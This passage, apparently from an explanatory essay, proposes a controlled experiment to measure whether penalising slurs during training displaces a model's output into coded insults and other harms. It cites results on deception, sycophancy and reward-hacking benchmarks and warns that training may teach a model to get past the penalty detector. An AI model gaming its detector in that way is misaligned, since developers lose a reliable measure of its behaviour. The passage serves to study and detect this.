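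In another experiment, from June 2026, OpenAI added a small share of conversations to reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being. It compared the result with models that had the same starting point and amount of training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. If each benchmark were equally likely to go up or down, about 26 would improve by chance.

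This is probably the best evidence that training on good behaviour reduces harms that nobody targeted. But the benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so they aren't 53 separate confirmations, and the number of improvements doesn't measure their size. Neither company's results show what happens to coded insults when a developer penalises slurs, because these experiments didn't vary a penalty on one harm.

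### An experiment that could measure displacement

A developer can measure displacement by training two copies of one model with the same prompts, amount of training and rewards, except that one copy is also penalised for slurs. The other copy is the control. The penalty should use an ordinary detector with known gaps, such as a word list, because a perfect detector would leave less room for substitutes.

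Before and after training, the developer would measure at least six kinds of bad output: slurs, coded insults, stereotypes in stories, insults to a group missing from the word list, bad medical advice and refusals of harmless requests. If $u_i$ is the rate of the penalised harm and $u_j$ the rate of another, the diversion share between them is

$$D_{ij} = \frac{u_j^{\text{penalty}} - u_j^{\text{control}}}{u_i^{\text{control}} - u_i^{\text{penalty}}}.$$

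Suppose the original model produces 100 slurs and 50 coded insults per 1,000 outputs. After training, the control produces 90 slurs and 60 coded insults, and the penalised copy produces 5 slurs and 70 coded insults. Compared with the original, the penalised copy has 20 more coded insults and 95 fewer slurs, which gives $20/95$, or 21%. But coded insults also rose in the control, so the penalty accounts for only part of the increase. The formula compares the penalised copy with the control instead, which gives $10/85$, or about 12%.

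Measuring an effect this small requires many outputs. With 1,000 outputs from each copy, the difference between 60 and 70 coded insults could easily be chance. About 10,000 from each would be enough to detect the same difference in rate, or more if many outputs share a prompt. Penalising each of the six harms in turn would give 30 diversion shares. At the usual 5% threshold for significance, one or two of those would look like real effects even if no penalty affected any other harm.

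The detector used for the penalty must not also measure the result, since training may have taught the model to get past it. A separate classifier or judge should score each harm, and the developer should separately count texts that contain both a slur and a coded insult. People who don't know which copy wrote a text should check a random sample, including texts that every classifier passed. To find stereotypes spread across many stories, they would have to compare groups of stories. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an OpenAI test suite for how well models follow the company's specification, which could help reveal problems that nobody thought to list.

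The prompts should include ordinary requests, hostile ones, and texts to translate or reword, with separate results for each, because an average can hide displacement on the hostile ones. The developer should also vary the strength of the penalty and the length of training, and repeat the whole experiment with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model. As a last step, they could penalise coded insults as well and see what happens to the other harms. The three views predict different results:

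| View | Diversion share from slurs to other harms | With longer training | After a further penalty on coded insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement is normal | Clearly positive for at least one harm | Rises | Another harm rises |
| Suppression usually spreads | Negative for similar harms, small for others | Stays negative for similar harms | Similar harms fall further |
| The other harms persist | Close to zero for all of them | Stays close to zero | Coded insults fall and the rest stay the same |

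Such an experiment need not take much compute. Each of Wu and Tang's training runs on a model with 3 to 4 billion parameters used about 51,000 answers. Testing three penalty strengths and a control, each four times to allow for chance, would take 16 such runs for each harm penalised. Saving copies of the model during training would show the effect of longer training without extra runs.
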